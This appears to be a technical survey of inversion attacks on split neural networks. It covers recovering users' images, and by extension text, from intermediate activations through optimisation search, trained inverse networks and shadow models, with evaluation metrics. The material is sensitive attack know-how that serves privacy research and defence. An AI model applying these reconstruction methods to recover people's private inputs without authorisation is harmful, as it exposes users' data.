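# Reconstructing Images from Split-Network Activations, and What It Shows about Language Models

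## Split networks, smashed data and what the attacker sees

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using stored weights, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. In split inference, a user's device (the client) computes the first few layers and a server computes the rest. In split learning, the two also train the network this way. The input, such as a photograph or a sentence, stays on the device, and the client sends the server the activations of its last layer, called smashed data. That layer is the split point, or cut layer.

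Computer vision researchers have studied for more than a decade how much of an image can be recovered from such activations. Starting in 2014, they reconstructed images by gradient descent with simple smoothness rules, then with trained inverse networks, and recently with image generators such as diffusion models. These attempts are called inversion attacks. Language models now run in the same split arrangement, but their input is a sequence of tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a pixel can take almost any shade.

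### Why split a network

Running a large network on a phone strains its processor, storage and battery. Sending every input to the cloud uses bandwidth and gives the raw data to whoever runs the server. He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, describe the usual compromise. The device runs the first few simple layers and sends their output, which is often much smaller than the raw input, to the cloud, which runs the computationally heavy layers. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) gives similar reasons for splitting language models between smartphones and servers, and reports finding no comprehensive study of how much information this leaks.

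Split learning was developed because a single hospital rarely has enough labelled scans to train a good classifier, and privacy law and limited patient consent stop hospitals from pooling their scans. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) proposed that radiology centres each train the early layers of a network on their own images while a server trains the rest. When 100 clients trained an image classifier this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, each client used 0.15 teraflops of computation, compared with 29.4 under federated learning, where every client trains a full copy of the network and shares only its weight updates.

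### One image and one sentence

One of the networks that He and colleagues attacked classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. It has six convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture and record how strongly each filter responds at each position, followed by two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. If the network is split after the fourth convolutional layer, the device runs the first four layers, setting negative responses to zero (an operation called ReLU), and sends the resulting stack of response maps to the server. The server runs the last four layers and returns ten scores, one per class. For a photograph of a dog, the "dog" score should be the highest.

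For a language model, the input might be the sentence "The biopsy was positive." The client's software cuts it into perhaps five tokens and looks up a vector for each in a table called the embedding matrix. Transformer layers then update these vectors, mixing in information from other positions. In a model that writes from left to right, each position draws only on itself and the positions before it. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which the client keeps the embedding matrix, the first two layers and the last two, and the tokens never leave the client's device. The server receives hidden states, runs the middle of the network and returns hidden states, from which the client works out the next word.

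An image network can shrink its input on the way to the split point, but a language model expands it. The sentence above takes 24 bytes to store, while its five hidden states, at a common width of 4,096 numbers each, take about 41 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. The argument that smashed data are safe because they are compact therefore fails for text.

### The word "smashed" and the early belief in it

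*Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) describes the training procedure. Alice has data and Bob has a supercomputer. Alice runs a batch of examples through her layers and sends Bob the output and the labels. Bob finishes the computation, measures the error and works backwards to obtain gradients, which show how each number should change to reduce the error. He updates his weights and sends the gradient at the split point back to Alice, who uses it to update hers. By the chain rule, the result is identical to training on one machine. In the experiments, the two accuracies on CIFAR-10 were nearly the same, at 92.43% for the split network and 92.45% for the whole one. In a U-shaped variant, Alice also holds the last layers, so she doesn't have to share the labels, which may record a disease.

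Neither of these 2018 papers uses the word "smashed", which appears the following year in work from the same MIT group. *Detailed comparison of communication efficiency of split learning and federated learning* (Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues, 2019) uses *q* for the "size of the smashed layer". With *p* training records, *K* clients and *N* weights, one pass over the data transmits 2*pq* numbers under split learning and 2*KN* under federated learning, so split learning sends less data once *N* exceeds *pq*/*K*. A slide from Vepakomma's 2019 talk *Split Learning* lists "Smash" next to anonymize, obfuscate and encrypt as a way to protect data. The word therefore implied protection before anyone had tested it much. The revised text of *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives what became the standard definition, the outputs at the cut layer, and warns that these values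 can reveal information about the underlying data.

Gupta and Raskar expected Alice's data to be protected, calling its reconstruction "extremely challenging", and they supported this with a counting argument. Reordering the *N* neurons of a fully connected layer yields an equivalent network, so there are at least *N*! arrangements, and they argued that Bob would have to go through them to undo Alice's computation. For 4,096 neurons, at one arrangement a second, that would take longer than the age of the universe. The argument is weak because it applies only to an attacker who guesses orderings one by one. An inverse network fitted to example pairs of inputs and activations learns the ordering along with everything else, without trying each possibility. The argument also requires a fully connected layer on the client's side, and clients usually hold the convolutional layers.

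*No Peek* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) gave better reasons to think that inputs would be hard to recover from activations. Deep layers hold compact representations, the server does not know the weights that produced them, and ReLU has no inverse, since an output of zero could have come from any negative number. These obstacles are real, but nobody had yet measured how large they were. The press took the hopeful view, and the project page for MIT Media Lab's *Split Learning* still lists a *Technology Review* story headed "A new AI method can train on medical records without revealing patient data".

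The group soon changed course. By 2020 Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues, in *NoPeek*, were treating reconstruction from activations as a realistic attack and training networks to resist it. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) argued in *Unleashing the Tiger* that a neural network lends itself to inversion because it is a smooth, differentiable function, and that splitting it adds only "security through obscurity". A more careful form of the older belief survives in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference*. The paper offers what it calls architectural privacy, meaning that raw text never crosses the network boundary, but it also reports that a simple attacker still recovers about 59% of the tokens.

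### What the attacker knows and does

He and colleagues sort attackers by what they know about the client's layers. A white-box attacker has the architecture and the weights, and can compute the activations of any candidate input and compare them with the smashed data. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but can run inputs through the client's layers and use the resulting pairs of inputs and activations to train an inverse network. A query-free attacker has neither the weights nor the ability to query the client's layers, and must first build a shadow model that imitates them. In every query-free case that He and colleagues consider, the attacker still knows what kind of data the network was trained on, such as small colour photographs. The attacker in *NoPeek* is close to the black-box case, with a leaked subset of the raw data and the matching activations.

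Attackers often have white-box access because, as He and colleagues point out, owners commonly download a published model and deploy it unchanged. The server's operator can download the same file. Gupta and Raskar conceded in 2018 that Bob could build a decoder if Alice revealed her weights, and a client running a public model has in effect revealed them. With split language models, the only secret may be whatever fine-tuning or further training the client has applied to its own few layers.

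Attackers also differ in whether they follow the protocol. An honest-but-curious (or "semi-honest") server follows it, but its operator keeps a copy of the smashed data and studies it. A malicious server departs from the protocol. This gives it a lot of power in split learning, because the client updates its layers with whatever gradients it receives. Pasquini and colleagues used false gradients to steer a client towards activations that they already knew how to invert. In split inference the client's weights are fixed, so a dishonest server can return wrong answers but cannot reshape the activations it receives. Most work on split inference therefore assumes an honest-but-curious server.

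Two other attacks have similar names. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues started from a trained face classifier and searched for an image that it would assign to a chosen person. The result is a representative face for that person, which need not match any one photograph. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, treat this work as the first of its kind. Gradient inversion works from the gradients that participants share during joint training. The attack on smashed data starts from the activations of one input and tries to reconstruct that input. He and colleagues also call this attack "model inversion", so a paper's title doesn't reliably show which attack it covers.

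### How inversion fails

Much of this work searches for an input that fits the evidence. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, write the search in a general form, here with slightly simpler symbols:

x̃ = argmin over x of [ L(f(x), z) + λR(x) ]

Here *f* stands for the client's layers and *z* for the smashed data. *L* measures the mismatch between the candidate's activations and *z*. *R* is the image prior, a penalty on candidates that do not look like natural images, and λ sets its weight.

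Such a search can go wrong because the activations no longer determine the input. A linear layer that turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 1,000 sends a family of inputs with at least 2,072 free dimensions to each output. ReLU and added noise discard more information. The attacker can then drive the mismatch *L* to zero and still have the wrong image. However, nearly all the inputs in that family look like static, and a prior that rules out static may leave few candidates, or only one. He and colleagues observe that the attacker has to put more weight on the prior as the split point gets deeper. But a strong prior can fill in details that were never in the activations, so a sharp, plausible reconstruction does not by itself prove that the activations contained those details.

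In other cases the activations do determine the input, but the search is too hard. *L* has many local minima, and gradient descent may stop in one where *L* is still well above zero. The search is especially hard for text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 3 × 10²² possible sequences of five tokens, and testing a billion of them a second would take roughly a million years, unless the attacker can determine the tokens one at a time, as recent attacks do. Gradient descent also can't move smoothly from one word to another, because the points between two token vectors don't correspond to any word.

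The difference matters to a defender because a better search method could recover information that is only hard to find, but no method can recover from the activations what the client's layers have destroyed.

A function that destroys nothing in this sense is called injective, meaning that it never gives two different inputs the same output. If the client's layers are injective on the inputs that matter, exact activations always determine the input. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference* cites a proof that the map from token sequences to a language model's hidden states is injective. Injectivity does not make the input easy to find. Multiplying two primes is quick and, apart from their order, injective, but recovering large primes from their product is slow. Two inputs to an injective function may also produce outputs so close together that rounding or a little noise makes them indistinguishable.

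### Measuring a reconstruction

The oldest measure compares pixels. Take the difference between original and reconstruction at every pixel, square it, and average: this is the mean squared error, or MSE. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts it on a logarithmic scale in decibels, with higher values for better reconstructions. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE).

If the MSE is 65, dividing 255² (65,025) by it gives almost exactly 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and multiplying by 10 gives a PSNR of 30 dB. The typical pixel is off by √65, about 8 steps out of 255, which is hard to notice in most photographs. A tenfold larger MSE, 650, gives 20 dB and a typical error of about 25 steps.

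PSNR has no notion of what a viewer notices. Shift a finely striped picture sideways by one pixel and the score collapses, though the picture looks the same. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images by brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightnesses of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. MS-SSIM, the multi-scale version, repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the images, so it measures coarse layout as well as fine texture.

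Two newer measures compare images using neural networks. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a pretrained vision network and adds up the differences between their activations at several layers, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. A lower score means the images are more similar. DINO similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two images' feature vectors from DINO, a vision network trained without labels. A value near 1 means that the images show much the same thing, even if their pixels differ.

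Which attack scores better can depend on the measure. *DRAG* (2025) compares a diffusion-based attack with a plain inverse network on CLIP-ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that treats an image as a sequence of 16-by-16-pixel patches. With the split after layer 12, the inverse network has the better MS-SSIM, 0.74 against 0.67. It does much worse on LPIPS, where lower is better, at 0.36 against 0.19, and on DINO similarity, at 0.67 against 0.93. A likely explanation is that the inverse network gets the layout right but blurs the image, while the diffusion attack adds sharp detail that is not always in the right place. An attacker trying to identify a face would rank the two attacks differently from one trying to read a number plate.

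Text is simpler to score than images, because a recovered token is either right or wrong. Token accuracy is the share of positions at which the recovered token equals the original, and exact match is the share of whole inputs recovered without error. Token accuracy can be much higher than exact match. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference* reports a token accuracy of 59% with the split after two layers. If errors were independent, an attacker at that level would recover a 20-token sentence perfectly only about once in 38,000 attempts, but could still guess the gist of many sentences. Token accuracy also counts every token equally, so recovering "the" earns as much credit as recovering a patient's surname.

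## 2014 to 2016: rebuilding images from features to understand networks

The methods that privacy researchers turned into attacks on split networks from 2017 onwards began as a way to find out what a network had learned. In 2012 AlexNet, a network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, beat earlier methods by a wide margin at sorting photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. AlexNet learned its filters during training, and nobody could say what each layer kept of a picture. Between 2014 and 2016 one group in Oxford and another in Freiburg tried to find out by turning a layer's activations, which this literature calls features, back into an image.

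### Searching for an image with matching features

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the network's features for it come close to the features of the original photograph. The network's weights stay fixed, and the search uses nothing about the original except those features. It looks for the image *x* that minimises

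‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x)

Φ stands for the network up to the chosen layer, and Φ₀ for the features of the original image. The first term is the mismatch between the reconstruction's features and the original's, divided by ‖Φ₀‖² so that it stays on the same scale, roughly 0 to 1, at every layer. The constant σ is the average length of a natural image treated as one long vector of pixels. It lets *x* have a length of about 1 while the network still receives pixel values in the range it was trained on. The other two terms are the image prior.

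R_α is the sum of |x_i|⁶ over all pixels, where x_i is the pixel's value after subtracting the average colour. Doubling a pixel's distance from the average multiplies its penalty by 64, so the term barely affects ordinary pixels but keeps extreme ones from reaching impossible values.

R_V is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

R_V(x) = Σ [ (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² ]^(β/2)

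The penalty grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for static and low for a photograph, in which most pixels nearly match their neighbours. The usual exponent is β = 1, which allows sharp edges because going from black to white along a row of pixels adds the same penalty in one jump as in ten small steps.

With β = 1, however, Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions were dotted with spikes, isolated pixels that stood out from their surroundings. AlexNet's first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time, and its pooling layers keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, so the features constrain some points of the image much more tightly than the pixels in between. Suppose that matching the features requires a brightness of 1 at one pixel on a black background. If each pair of neighbouring pixels counts separately (a slight simplification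 of the formula), a lone bright pixel differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours, for a total penalty of 4. Giving those neighbours a brightness of 0.25 softens the spot but raises the penalty to 6, because the boundary of the bright area is now longer, so the spike remains. With β = 2, the lone pixel still has a penalty of 4 but the softened spot has a penalty of 3, so the spike disappears. The picture also looks washed out, because the penalty for one jump from black to white is now ten times that for ten equal steps. Mahendran and Vedaldi used β = 2. Their longer paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015), shows that 1.5 also removes the spikes.

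To minimise the objective they used gradient descent with momentum. Backpropagation gives the gradient ∇E with respect to the pixels. The algorithm keeps a running velocity *v* and repeats

v ← 0.9v − η∇E(x),  x ← x + v

where η is the step size. The velocity averages the last several gradients, so the search keeps moving in directions on which they agree and damps those on which they cancel. After a few hundred steps the step size drops tenfold, and the search continues until it converges. One image takes about six seconds on a graphics processor.

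A two-pixel image shows what the prior contributes. Suppose the network outputs only the sum of the two pixels and the true image is (0.9, 0.1), so the attacker or researcher sees 1.0. Every pair that adds up to 1.0 matches the features exactly. Total variation picks the pair with the smallest difference, (0.5, 0.5), so the reconstruction is uniform grey even though the original had a bright pixel next to a dark one.

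The method is still in use. *Hypersolid (2026)*, a paper on training vision networks, visualises its model by matching features under a total variation penalty. It starts with a canvas of 28 by 28 pixels and enlarges it in stages to 224 by 224, shifting the image randomly by up to 32 pixels during optimisation. The 2015 paper had adopted this random shifting, called jitter, from Google's "inceptionism" images and found that it gave crisper results.

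### A small error in features, a large one in pixels

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a close copy of AlexNet trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They counted every convolution, ReLU, pooling and normalisation step as a separate layer, which gives 20. They reconstructed 100 validation images, which the network had not trained on, from each layer. Their error measure is the distance between the features of the reconstruction and those of the original, as a percentage of the average distance between the features of two different test images.

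With the prior weights that they chose for each depth, the error rose above 20% at only four of the 20 layers, with a maximum of 25.7% at the fifth convolution. At the last layer, FC8, which holds the 1,000 class scores, the error was only 8.5%. This looks remarkable, since a 227 by 227 colour image contains 154,587 numbers.

The figure is low because it compares features rather than images. At FC8, the last layer, a great many images have almost the same class scores as the original but look nothing like it. Making the prior a hundred times weaker reduced the error at that layer from 8.5% to 5.3%. But when the two researchers lowered the prior's weight considerably, the results bore "barely any resemblance to a natural image", so they kept the strong prior for the deep layers to get images that people could interpret.

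The longer paper defends this choice of measure. Its purpose was to study what a network ignores, which calls for an image that differs from the original but has the same features. Someone trying to recover a private photograph wants an image close to the original. A second team later measured the distance in pixels too, again relative to the average distance between two different test images. The FC8 reconstructions had an error of 9% in features and 84% in pixels, so in pixels they were nearly as far from the originals as a test image picked at random.

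Reconstructions from the first few layers were nearly exact, and those from all the convolutional layers stayed photographic, though they grew fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers were collages of parts. A flamingo reconstructed from the last two layers appeared as several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different places and sizes. The 2015 paper reports 24 searches for each image and layer, each from a different random starting point. Except under the strongest prior, all 24 ended with nearly the same feature error, so they were not getting stuck at different error levels. In a small study, 13 people found reconstructions made with at least a weak prior easier to understand than those made with none, at every layer shown.

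### Training a second network to do the inversion

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) replaced the search with a trained inverse network. They ran the ImageNet training images through a frozen AlexNet, recorded the features, and trained a second network to reconstruct each image from its features. To invert FC8, this network passes the 1,000 scores through three fully connected layers, arranges the result as a 4 by 4 grid, and doubles the width and height five times to produce a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. Each AlexNet layer needed its own inverse network, and training took 15 to 60 passes over the data.

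Training minimises the sum of ‖x − *f*(φ)‖² over all the example pairs, where x is the image, φ is its features and *f* is the inverse network. This loss compares pixels, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi compared features. There is no hand-written prior, so the inverse network learns about natural images only from the examples.

Squared error has a consequence that runs through everything built on this method. Take all the images that share one set of features, and let *m* be their average. For any guess *g*,

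average of ‖x − g‖² = average of ‖x − m‖² + ‖g − m‖²

The first part on the right does not depend on the guess, and the second is zero only when *g* = *m*. The network therefore does best by returning the average of all the images that fit the features, weighted by how common they are. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this the expected pre-image. If the features determine that an animal has brown fur but not where each hair lies, the average over all the possible positions is a smooth brown patch. Blur in the output therefore shows which details the features do not determine.

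The two-pixel network gives the same result. The sum is again 1.0 and the true image is (0.9, 0.1), but now the inverse network has been trained on images. Suppose only two training images add up to 1.0, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), and they are equally common. The trained network returns their average, (0.75, 0.25), which matches neither. This is still a better guess on average than the grey pair, (0.5, 0.5), that total variation produced. Its mean squared error is 0.0225 whichever image was the original, while the grey pair's is 0.16 if the original was (0.9, 0.1) and 0.01 if it was (0.6, 0.4), or 0.085 on average.

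Once trained, the inverse network reconstructs an image in one forward pass, which takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for the search. It also needs no gradients from the network under study, so it suits a black-box attacker. Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted local binary patterns, an older image descriptor that records whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbours. Because the descriptor has no useful gradient, the search cannot invert it.

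The learned prior can also add information that the descriptors lack. The Freiburg pair computed several of these older descriptors from greyscale versions of the photographs and trained the inverse networks to output colour. The networks often coloured grass, sky and sea correctly, although the descriptors contained no colour, because they had learned which colours usually go with such textures. Where the content did not suggest a colour, as with people's clothes, they sometimes left areas grey and occasionally chose the wrong colour.

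### What reaches the class scores

The inverse networks for AlexNet produced images that lost fine detail steadily through the convolutional layers and then became much worse at FC6, the first fully connected layer. Dosovitskiy and Brox reported roughly twice the pixel error at FC6 as at CONV5, the last convolutional layer. Figures they published the following year show a smaller jump, from 35% to 51%. In both sets of figures, this is the largest increase from one layer to the next. A fully connected layer mixes all positions of the image together, and training for classification does not require it to keep track of where things were.

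The last layers keep a surprising amount of information about colour and position. Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions from FC7, and even from the 1,000 scores of FC8, were blurry but had the right colours, with large objects in roughly the right places. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the same layers were sharper, but their colours and positions were wrong. Both groups worked from nearly identical networks, so the difference lies in the methods. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search with a smoothness prior failed to use the colour information in the features. Most images that produce a given set of scores don't look like anything real, and their colours can be anything. The natural photographs that produce those scores mostly agree in colour, so averaging over them preserves the shared colour.

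To find which of the 1,000 scores carry information about colour, Dosovitskiy and Brox took a photograph of a red apple, changed its hue to make a green and a blue version, and ran all three through AlexNet. They then gave the inverse network all of each image's scores, only the five largest, or all but the five largest, with the omitted scores set to zero. The inverse network recovered the right colour from the full set of scores. Removing the five largest hardly hurt the reconstruction, which means most of the information about the image lies in the small scores for classes outside the top five. A red apple presumably gets slightly higher scores than a green one for strawberries and pomegranates. The evidence is a handful of pictures rather than a measured average, but it fits an observation by Hinton and colleagues that a classifier's small probabilities carry more information than its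 top answer.

The exact sizes of the activations also mattered little in FC6 and FC7. When the researchers replaced every non-zero activation with one fixed value, leaving only the pattern of which neurons were active, the reconstruction barely changed. Setting a random half of the activations to zero did more damage. In FC6, the on-off pattern contained virtually everything the inverse network could use, so a client that rounded these activations very coarsely before sending them would gain little protection.

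These results leave open whether AlexNet's deep layers lose detail because they are small or because of how the network was trained. To separate the two, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders, in which an encoder and a decoder learn together to reproduce the input. The encoder had AlexNet's architecture and the decoder had that of the inverse network, and the only change was that training also adjusted AlexNet's weights. Reconstructions from the deeper layers had much lower errors than with AlexNet frozen, and those from CONV5 were almost perfect. Layers of the same size can therefore carry far more of the image than they do after training for classification. The gap in error estimates how much image information classification training discards, though a stronger decoder might reconstruct more from the frozen network and narrow the gap.

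In a split network, training for classification helps the client because it discards image detail as a side effect. But it discards detail only where this happens to help classification, and most of the image remains at the convolutional layers, where clients usually cut the network.

### Sharper pictures through a different loss

Dosovitskiy and Brox soon tried to reduce the blur. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) trains a similar inverse network on the sum of three losses. The feature loss compares the rebuilt image with the original after passing both through a comparison network, usually AlexNet up to CONV5. The adversarial loss, an idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs, introduced in 2014), comes from a second network called the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell rebuilt images from real photographs while the inverse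 network learns to make it fail. The third loss is the squared pixel error used earlier, included with a very small weight to keep training stable.

They then removed parts of the loss and rebuilt images from FC6. The pixel loss alone gave the usual blurry images. Adding the adversarial loss made them sharp, but they showed different objects from the originals, because any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry prediction satisfies both losses. The pixel and feature losses together gave noisy images. The feature and adversarial losses together gave images that were sharp and close to the originals in content. Adding the pixel loss changed these images little but made training less sensitive to its settings. With all three losses, the reconstructions from CONV5 were nearly perfect.

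The paper reports the error of each method in pixels and in features. Each cell in this table gives the pixel error, then the feature error, as percentages of the average distance between two different test images.

| Method | CONV5 | FC6 | FC7 | FC8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi, search with total variation | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
| Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015, pixel loss | 35 / – | 51 / – | 56 / – | 58 / – |
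| Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016, three losses | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |

A single grey image, the average of all photographs, gives a baseline for the pixel errors. A typical photograph is about √2 times as far from another photograph as from this image, so the grey image would have an error of roughly 70%. The search never achieved a lower pixel error than the grey image, even from CONV5, where its reconstructions were plainly recognisable.

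The sharp reconstructions of 2016 have higher pixel error than the blurry ones of 2015. The two-pixel network shows why. An inverse network that always returned a real image, choosing between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) at random, would be exactly right half the time and have a mean squared error of 0.09 the other half. Its average error would be 0.045, twice that of the blurry compromise, so a blurry image scores better than a guess at one plausible image. Dosovitskiy and Brox give a more visual example in a preprint of the same paper: a plain grey rectangle is only half as far from a pattern of black and white stripes as the same pattern shifted by one stripe.

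The feature errors show the opposite pattern. The two researchers also trained the new network on FC6 with the pixel loss alone, and its output had a pixel error of 46% and a feature error of 79%. Several images can all fit the features while their average does not. In the two-pixel example the average does fit, because a sum is linear and (0.75, 0.25) still adds up to 1.0. But AlexNet isn't linear, and a blurred image of a dog doesn't produce the same features as a sharp one.

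The 2016 network still returns one image for each set of features. Its makers wanted to generate many images that fit the same features, and they considered adding random noise to the network's input. This does not work because the training data pairs each set of features with a single image, so training does not reward variety. Attackers later generated varied images by using ready-made image generators as generative priors.

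### Inverse networks on newer architectures

Inverse networks did not become a standard tool after AlexNet. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, attribute this to the computation needed to train one for every layer of a large model, and propose a method that needs less. They train a small inverse module for each stage to rebuild only the activations of the stage before it, then chain the modules together to reconstruct the image.

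They applied both versions to several transformers. An ordinary inverse network reached a PSNR of 22.2 dB from the final encoder output of a Vision Transformer (ViT), which classifies images, and the ViT classified 60% of the rebuilt images correctly. For DETR, a model that locates objects, the PSNR was 14.1 dB from the encoder and 12.3 dB from the decoder. The DETR reconstructions were greyish, as an average over many possible images would be. The modular chain gave stronger colours and more recognisable objects, but a larger pixel error.

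A detail that an inverse network fails to recover may still be present in the original network's features, as AlexNet's colours demonstrated. Rathjens and colleagues recoloured objects in photographs and found that a green stop sign came back red in reconstructions from DETR's decoder but stayed green in those from the ViT. As an independent check, they measured both models' accuracy on recoloured images. DETR's accuracy at finding objects did not change, while the ViT's accuracy at classifying fell. A model whose performance does not depend on colour can discard it without becoming less accurate, so DETR probably lost the colour itself, rather than the inversion failing to recover it.

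They traced the difference mainly to architecture. In their experiments, DETR begins with a convolutional network that removes much of the detail before the transformer layers, while the ViT cuts the image into patches and applies a linear map that loses nothing. DETR's reconstructions still lost colour and shape after they retrained it as a classifier, but kept more detail when they removed the upper blocks of its convolutional network.

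The training objective also matters. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, two image encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with their captions, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and fill in hidden parts of images. For each encoder, the researchers trained an inverse network with squared error on 115,000 photographs. SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes tested. This supports the autoencoder finding of 2015, but does not completely isolate the effect of the objective, because the encoders' training data also differed somewhat and the score compares what the images show rather than their pixels. At the smallest size, the encoders turn a 224 by 224 image in three colours into a 14 by 14 grid with 768 numbers in each cell. Both come to 150,528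 numbers, so the size of the activations alone does not force the encoder to lose information.

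## 2017 to 2019: the first attacks on split image classifiers

While vision researchers were inverting features to understand networks, systems engineers were looking for faster ways to run the same networks on phones. In *Neurosurgeon*, Kang, Hauswald and colleagues (2017) timed AlexNet on a 152-kilobyte photograph. A server's graphics processor classified it in 6 milliseconds, but uploading it took 95 milliseconds over Wi-Fi, 180 over LTE and 870 over 3G. A mobile graphics processor classified it in 81 milliseconds, with no upload. Running the first layers on the device and the rest on the server can be faster than either option if the first layers' output is smaller than the photograph.

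Neurosurgeon is a scheduler that looks for the best split point. It predicts how long each layer will take on the device and on the server, and for every possible split point *j* it computes

T(j) = device time for layers 1 to j + D_j / B + server time for the layers after j

where D_j is the size of layer *j*'s output and *B* is the upload bandwidth. It then picks the split with the smallest total, or the one that uses the least of the device's energy. The formula has no term for privacy.

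For AlexNet over Wi-Fi, the fastest split was between the last pooling layer and FC6, the first fully connected layer. It took half as long as sending the photograph to the server. This split is fast because pooling has already shrunk the data and the server runs FC6, which alone accounts for 45% of the device's running time. FC6 is also the layer at which Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions became much worse. The fastest split therefore gives the server almost the last activations from which it could rebuild the photograph well.

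Kang and colleagues tested 48 combinations of eight networks, two mobile processors and three kinds of wireless link. When set to minimise delay, the scheduler split the network between the device and the server in only one combination, AlexNet on the graphics processor over Wi-Fi. It sent the raw input to the server in 18 combinations and ran the whole network on the device in the other 29. Because the scheduler's choice depends on bandwidth, a user could have one photograph processed privately and the next uploaded whole.

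### Early attempts to measure the leak

Li, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *PrivyNet*, treated the split point as a privacy setting. In their scheme, the client runs the first layers of VGG-16, a public classifier with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers, and a cloud service trains a new classifier on the activations. To measure how much the activations revealed, they trained an inverse network to rebuild CIFAR-10 photographs from them and scored the results by PSNR. The score fell when the client ran more layers or sent fewer channels (the separate response maps that a layer produces). To hold an attacker to 17 dB, their method has the client run six layers, counting pooling, and send four channels. If 28 dB is acceptable, the client needs to run only one layer.

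These scores are for an attacker who does not know which layers the client is running. Li and colleagues conceded that knowing them would allow stronger attacks and make the leak "very hard to evaluate and limit". They proposed hiding which layers were used by drawing them from a pool of public networks and leaving out some channels.

*YerbaBuena* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) considered a cloud service that hosts the entire network. An intruder in the cloud who has the weights of the early layers, or can query them, can rebuild a user's input from the activations those layers produce. The paper's example was a photograph of a car's dashboard that showed the car's make, speed, location and direction of travel. Its system runs the early layers in a secure enclave, a protected region of memory that even the server's administrator cannot read, and the deeper layers on ordinary hardware.

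### Three attacks on one user's image

In 2019, Zecheng He and colleagues treated the server as the attacker and tried to recover the image the client had just processed. Two of their three methods closely resemble Mahendran and Vedaldi's search and Dosovitskiy and Brox's inverse network, although the paper cites neither pair.

They attacked their eight-layer CIFAR-10 network and LeNet, a small network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, which they trained on greyscale images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They split LeNet after its first or second convolutional layer, and the CIFAR-10 network after its first, fourth or sixth. In each case the server held all the fully connected layers, as was common in practice.

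For a white-box attacker, they proposed regularised maximum likelihood estimation, or rMLE. It searches for the image *x* that minimises

‖f(x) − z‖² + λ · TV(x)

where *f* stands for the client's layers, *z* for the smashed data and TV for total variation with β = 1. The name comes from statistics. If the smashed data were the image's true activations plus random Gaussian noise, the image with the smallest squared distance would be the most likely one, and the total variation term "regularises" the estimate.

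The search starts from a uniform grey image and uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each pixel. He and colleagues used 500 steps for shallow splits and 5,000 steps with a tenth of the step size for deep ones. Every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the client's layers, and the attacker has to repeat the search for each image. But the method needs no training images and no access to the client's device.

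For a black-box attacker, He and colleagues trained an inverse network with squared pixel error, as Dosovitskiy and Brox had. They gave it a different architecture from the client's, since the two need not be similar. They tried three sources of images for querying the client's layers: the classifier's own training set, different images from the same distribution, and random noise.

A query-free attacker still holds the server's layers. He and colleagues put a new network *g* in the client's place and trained it on labelled images while keeping the server's layers fixed. The training minimises the classification error of the combined network:

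g = argmin over g of the average of CrossEntropy( f₂(g(x)), y )

Here *f*₂ stands for the server's layers, *x* for an image and *y* for its label. The attacker assumes that the server's layers will classify correctly only if *g* produces activations like the real client's. The trained *g* is called a shadow model, and the attacker runs the rMLE search through it as if it were the client's network. The attacker trains the shadow model only once but must run a separate search for each image.

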